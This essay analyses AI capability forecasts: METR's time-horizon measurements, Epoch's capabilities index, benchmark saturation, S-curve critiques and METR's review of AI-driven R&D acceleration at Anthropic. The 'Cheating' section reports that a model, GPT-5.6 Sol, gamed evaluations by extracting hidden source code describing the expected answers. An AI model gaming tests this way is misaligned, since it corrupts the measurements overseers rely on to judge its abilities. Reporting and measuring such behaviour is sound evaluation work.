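The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People who expect AI to outperform humans soon often extrapolate this trend.

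### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take from one second to more than 20 hours. One of the longer tasks is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

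METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers, who are slower than people familiar with the code.

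Each model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

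For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that *β* is about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 81% on a one-hour task and 17% on a task that takes a month of working hours. Because success declines gradually with task length, a model with a 12-hour horizon will fail at many much shorter tasks.

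Finally, METR plots frontier models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task may be higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

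### From 12 hours to a working month

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
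| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from a January update by METR (2026). In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too high. The Opus 4.6 figure already includes the correction, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports the figure's very wide interval. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

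The doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts. In the January update it was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. People also often quote a figure of about four months. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

The table shows when the best model would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. That is 14 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so reaching it takes 3.8 doublings. The table also shows the date for an 80% horizon of the same length, which takes 7.2 doublings from the current 1 hour 10 minutes.

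| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

By November 2026 these three rates implied horizons of about 110, 62 and 33 hours for the best model. But all three are well above 16 hours, so METR's task suite could not have shown which rate was right.

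METR has since enlarged its test suite with harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from the new suite in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

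### How much the measurements can bear

If every task in METR's suite took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be double its true value. The doubling time would stay the same, and each date in the table would move later by only one doubling time. Errors that affect all models equally therefore matter much less for the trend than errors that affect only the newest models.

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only one or two people finished the task. In November, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for that uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in task lengths as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed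 by less than 10% in every version.

This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Unusually fast testers would make every task look shorter, which would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, long tasks would look shorter than they are and the slope would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

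A more serious problem is that METR has few tasks that are hard for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR has human timings for just five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. Leaving out the 34 public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the result may be genuine, but it shows that a few tasks can change the estimated horizon by hours.

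Errors in task length also tend to inflate the highest results, because the tasks that look longest are partly those whose length METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's result to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes if it also excludes the public tasks. Starting from the lower figure would delay the projected date for reaching a working month by about five months, assuming a four-month doubling time. The choice of doubling time is still the bigger uncertainty, since it shifts that date by 13 months.

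It is unclear whether the recent acceleration is real. The January update's change to the task suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. Lee thinks the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. In comments published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon work's main authors also said in January that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

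#### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks it makes little sense to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Models do badly on some tasks that people finish quickly, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and do well on some that take people a long time.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reply to Marcus's claim that human time means little. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI from which models passed it, without using human times. These estimates matched the logarithm of human time fairly well (*R*² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.3 times as much human time. They also found that horizons double about every six months, though this figure isn't fully independent evidence because they used METR's timings to convert difficulty into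 hours. Still, human time would not predict AI failures this well if Marcus were right.

However, the match between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relationship and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are barely harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

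If ability had improved steadily, horizons should have grown much more slowly once they passed 30 minutes. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later, a doubling about every 80 days. The next twelvefold increase, to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, took about 97 days per doubling. Growth slowed only mildly over a range that Fithian considers much harder, so the underlying ability may have improved faster in the second period. But the Opus 4.6 figure is noisy enough that this conclusion could be wrong.

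#### 50% or 80%?

A tool that fails half the time cannot replace a person in most work. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so the second column of dates is much later. METR replies that both horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring higher reliability delays a milestone but does not prevent it.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the curve used to fit the data. Models sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons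 by up to 100%.

The method breaks down at very high success rates. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

#### Cheating

In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

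| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the working month by the last method, but was no better than Opus 4.6 by the first. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is sensible, but METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, so the measurement can't also be used to test the trend.

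### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks mostly involve computers, but the claim that AI will outpace humans covers many domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons doubling every two to six months in software, science and mathematics. The horizons differ greatly in length, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

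Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many kinds of test in a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each AI model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* is high if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

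Ho and colleagues fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Chess ratings work similarly for players who have never played each other. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The published index uses a different scale.

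The index gives each model a single score, which can't capture how unevenly a model performs across fields. Claude models did better at coding than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The index can therefore show that models are improving in general, but not that they have passed humans in any particular field.

On this scale, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. This is consistent with the exponential growth METR found, because ability on this scale rises with the logarithm of the time horizon (*R*² = 0.85). Whether progress is linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the units used to measure it.

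Extending the line from GPT-5 at 0.55 units a year and converting the result with the paper's formula gives a horizon of about 8 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but 8 hours is well within its interval. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast an ability of 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula, however, converts an ability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. The conversion is too rough to give a precise figure, and no model in their data had a horizon close to that long.

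Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year on the published scale after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

In a backtest, a forecaster hides the later data, extends the trend from the earlier data and checks the result. A forecaster who extended the old rate from April 2024 would have fallen about 7 points further behind every year. But adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's August 2025 score of 150 gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month. The same method failed when the rate changed and worked when the rate stayed constant, and its success in the second period doesn't help predict the next change. A fair backtest of the index also has to hide later scores when estimating earlier models' abilities, because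 every new score can shift the whole scale.

### How fast benchmarks saturate

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores are from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, while the June 2026 version has 43, and Epoch's update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so the corrections may explain some of the rise. But even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best model in 2025 scored far less.

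A model's test score can depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all solvable by humans. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best model 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the March score, and it is still a large gain in six months.

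A benchmark can saturate quickly even if ability grows at a steady rate. In Ho and colleagues' formula, ability must increase by 5.9 divided by the benchmark's slope for a score to rise from 5% to 95%. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, that takes 2.7 years with a slope of 4, but only 14 months with a slope of 9. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months. Either its problems are all about equally hard for models, or models improved faster at mathematics than they did overall, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

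### Exponential growth, a plateau or a straight line?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most direct challenge to METR's trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. An S-curve rises faster and faster until its midpoint, then slows and levels off. The midpoint of their curve was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. They concluded that progress was levelling off or possibly linear.

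The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has its midpoint in mid-2025, when METR's horizons were a little over 100 minutes on the task suite they used. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so this one's must be about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, though with a wide interval. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on a newer suite, which tends to give higher values, but the change of suite can't account for a gap that large.

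A straight-line extrapolation did no better. Horizons grew from about 40 minutes in December 2024 to 173 minutes in November 2025, or roughly 12 minutes a month. At that pace, they would have been less than three and a half hours in February 2026.

Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the past data much more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, determine almost all of the result. An error of 20% on a 173-minute horizon adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares, while an error of 100% on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a doubling counts the same at any length, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

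They also proposed a second model, which has held up somewhat better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that developers began to train models for in 2024. The first curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. This model's forecasts stay close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes gives a horizon of about 6.4 hours by that date, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon almost twice as long in February, and Mythos Preview's was 16 hours or more. If horizons did flatten in July, they did so at a higher level than the model predicts. METR's usual rule gives GPT-5.6 Sol about the same horizon as Opus 4.6, which would fit a plateau, but METR doesn't trust that measurement. The continued growth in METR's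 November results and in Epoch's index is evidence against a plateau.

Ge and colleagues were more interested in showing that exponential forecasts are fragile than in making their own forecast, and their general point still holds. The early part of an S-curve, well before its midpoint, looks exponential. If the curve starts out doubling every four months, it is 1.5% below the exponential two years before the midpoint and 11% below it one year before. No one could see an 11% gap in a series whose latest interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

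But the forecast depends heavily on when the S-curve reaches its midpoint. If a 12-hour horizon comes two years before the midpoint, the ceiling is 780 hours. If it comes one year before, the ceiling is 108 hours, and even the best model never reaches a horizon of one working month. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

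Ge and colleagues also proved that a series of S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential as long as new ones keep starting. On this view, reasoning became the source of growth when gains from larger models faded, and further growth depends on another breakthrough. People who extend METR's line assume that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the usual rate. Breakthroughs have done so for years, but, as with the farming and industrial revolutions, a rate based on a few events is very uncertain.

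### Objections that don't depend on the curve

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, worries about cost. Models do better when they produce more reasoning before they answer, but this uses more computing power for every question. Developers can increase that spending tenfold only a few times before a model costs more than the person it would replace. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his series on the EA Forum.

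Time horizons don't resolve this objection, because METR checks that each model has a large enough budget and doesn't adjust the horizon for cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. But OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, and high scores can be cheap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, for $0.52 a task. Ord's point matters most for definitions of AGI that include a price, such as LEAP's limit of five times the cost of human labour.

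Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however much is spent on them. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls them "not a viable path" to it. One of his long-standing arguments is that errors accumulate as a model writes one piece of text after another. If each piece has some chance of going wrong, he argues, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail.

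The same arithmetic can also explain why horizons grow so fast. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who showed that small gains in accuracy at each step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same 50% chance of finishing 693 steps. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, which many of METR's longer tasks require. This weakens the argument from accumulating errors, but LeCun could still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. METR's tasks do not test that, because almost all of them are done on a computer.

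There is better evidence for a narrower limit, which is that measured trends may not extend to tasks a computer can't check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on companies' real research tasks are much shorter than METR's and are growing more slowly. So models may surpass human experts in programming well before they do in management or politics.

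Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation has usually failed in the opposite direction. People who extend current trends tend to imagine better versions of current systems and miss abilities that don't exist yet. In 2013, economists expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write out the rules. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or question answering. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks AI can already do fairly well, but not for those it can't do at all.

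For those tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that they are possible with about 10²⁴ calculations of training. Developers already use more than that, so he concludes that they lack a good enough learning method. Evolution found one, and he takes 10⁴⁵ calculations as an upper limit on its search. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ calculations in total by 2025, which is 15 to 19 tenfold increases short of that limit. He expected their total to grow a thousandfold, or three tenfold increases, by 2030. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success by then is 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves about 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He considers that too low because developers can make up for worse methods with more computing power.

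His figure is about as speculative as the ones in Davidson's model, and it depends heavily on the limit of 10⁴⁵. But his historical examples show that extrapolating a trend in existing abilities can underestimate what comes next. A trend can also steepen if AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, according to METR findings reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

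## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI capability assumes that researchers will keep producing improvements at the same rate. That assumption fails if AI systems take over more and more of the research. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old rate. If research runs twice as fast, the milestone is 12 months away. If the speed doubles again after six months, the milestone is nine months away. But if a shortage of chips returns research to its old speed after six months, the milestone is 18 months away.

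Forecasters can easily count this effect twice. AI tools may already have helped developers build the newest models on METR's time-horizon chart, so anyone who extends the recent trend already includes that help. The forecast would be too cautious only if the speed-up grew further. Forecasters therefore need to know how much AI speeds up research today and whether the speed-up is still growing. Until November 2026, most of the public evidence came from AI companies.

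### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic also shared data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

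METR's main public measurement is how much faster Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, they have gained points about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

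| Data or method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

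The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method. Estimates from other methods range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Anthropic's figure of 1.7 is lower than METR's because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make their growth since then look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. Forecasters of AI as a whole need to consider the lower figure, because Anthropic is one of several companies at the frontier.

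Most of the METR staff on the project share the overall judgement of "about twice", but it is subjective and covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the index consists of tasks with easily checked answers. METR's report lists the use of such tasks as one reason the true acceleration may be smaller. Another is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like a speed-up. However, METR also notes that some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

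### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company can improve its models faster by using more chips, hiring more people, finding a better training method or giving its researchers better AI tools. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

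Much of the public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic staff's reports about themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

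Anthropic's employees claimed a fourfold productivity gain in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having employees who worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thought this was very unlikely, and said that believing it would radically shorten its forecast timelines.

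The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it ignores the quality of the code. Kwa (2026) found that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried implies that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with him, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, which may not hold because AI can easily write long code.

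#### Why a doubling would need so much help

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling each researcher's output would not be enough to double the rate at which models improve. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods, which let them get more from the same computing power. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling total progress requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

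(1 + *s*) / *s*.

This is 3 if methods accounted for half of earlier progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this experimental computing power matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

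With the same chips for experiments, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra arrives at a labour gain of roughly ten times, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes.

Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, which Cotra finds surprising. But the agreement depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more and the exponent were 0.7, tripling the pace of progress in methods would take only about five times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 39 times. Under METR's lower estimate, total progress is 1.4 times as fast. If methods supplied half of earlier progress, the square-root formula then requires only about 3.2 times the labour,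 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So a true gain of three, ten or even 39 times could fit reasonable assumptions, and the polls can't confirm METR's estimate.

#### Assistants and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

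METR also looked for bottlenecks, meaning shortages that would hold up progress however much AI helped. It saw no evidence of a significant one within the next 12 months, whether in new methods, training compute, experimental compute or data. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more details. The finding also covers only whether progress can continue, not whether it will keep accelerating. METR still sees a significant risk of faster acceleration, partly because it found no strongly diminishing returns.

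### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the full version, which was about 100 pages long. A table in the public version lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

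Readers can therefore examine the index scores and argue about the trend line, but they can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI or why it thinks no bottleneck is close. Those two findings matter most for extrapolation. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it, and METR's team disagreed about parts of it.

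Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

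The public version of the company's August risk report seems to understate the speed-up from AI, even though the company had a reason to exaggerate it: it was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors. In that version, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In it, the company called a true figure above two plausible, but thought it more likely that the estimate was too high. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

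The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at about that level. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

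One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also says it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

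### From a doubled pace to forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the report the biggest single reason for the change. They infer from it that AI currently speeds up progress to 1.7 times the old rate. Taking 80% of the increase implied by METR's figure of 1.9 gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

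This 1.7 is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's two estimates. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If AI's share is 80% in both cases, the acceleration from AI alone would be 1.24 or 2.6.

Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect it in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, the group's term for AGI, will exist before 2028. That is close to Lin's forecast for the end of 2027.

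The group used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 | The recent rate of progress continues without speeding up |
| Exponential extension of staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 | The self-reports |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its research tasks |
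| Extra research speed per index point | July or December 2027 | July assumes no meaningful automation a year earlier; December assumes the self-reports are accurate |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Better software alone can keep accelerating research |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | The model's equations, and 1.7 being right |

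Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but this agreement is weaker support than six separate measurements would be. Two of the rows include the self-reports that METR calls very weak evidence. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can keep speeding up further improvements without more chips, so it can't be evidence that this will happen. All the methods also have to extrapolate from today's AI assistants to a system that could replace a whole research staff, which nobody has observed.

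The straight-line method is probably the most cautious, because it assumes no further acceleration, but it still requires converting index scores into a measure of research taste. Designing an AI evaluation requires research taste, and models failed to do it in METR's November tests, which is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores measure that kind of judgement.

The filtered model runs many simulated histories with different settings and discards those that do not reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Before METR's report, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, so the remaining histories are extreme cases in the original forecast. If that low probability was reasonable, METR's estimate may be too high. If METR was five times as likely to publish what it did when the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as when it was lower, a 4% chance would rise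 to only 17%. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to favour a speed-up of at least 1.7 by 24 to 1.

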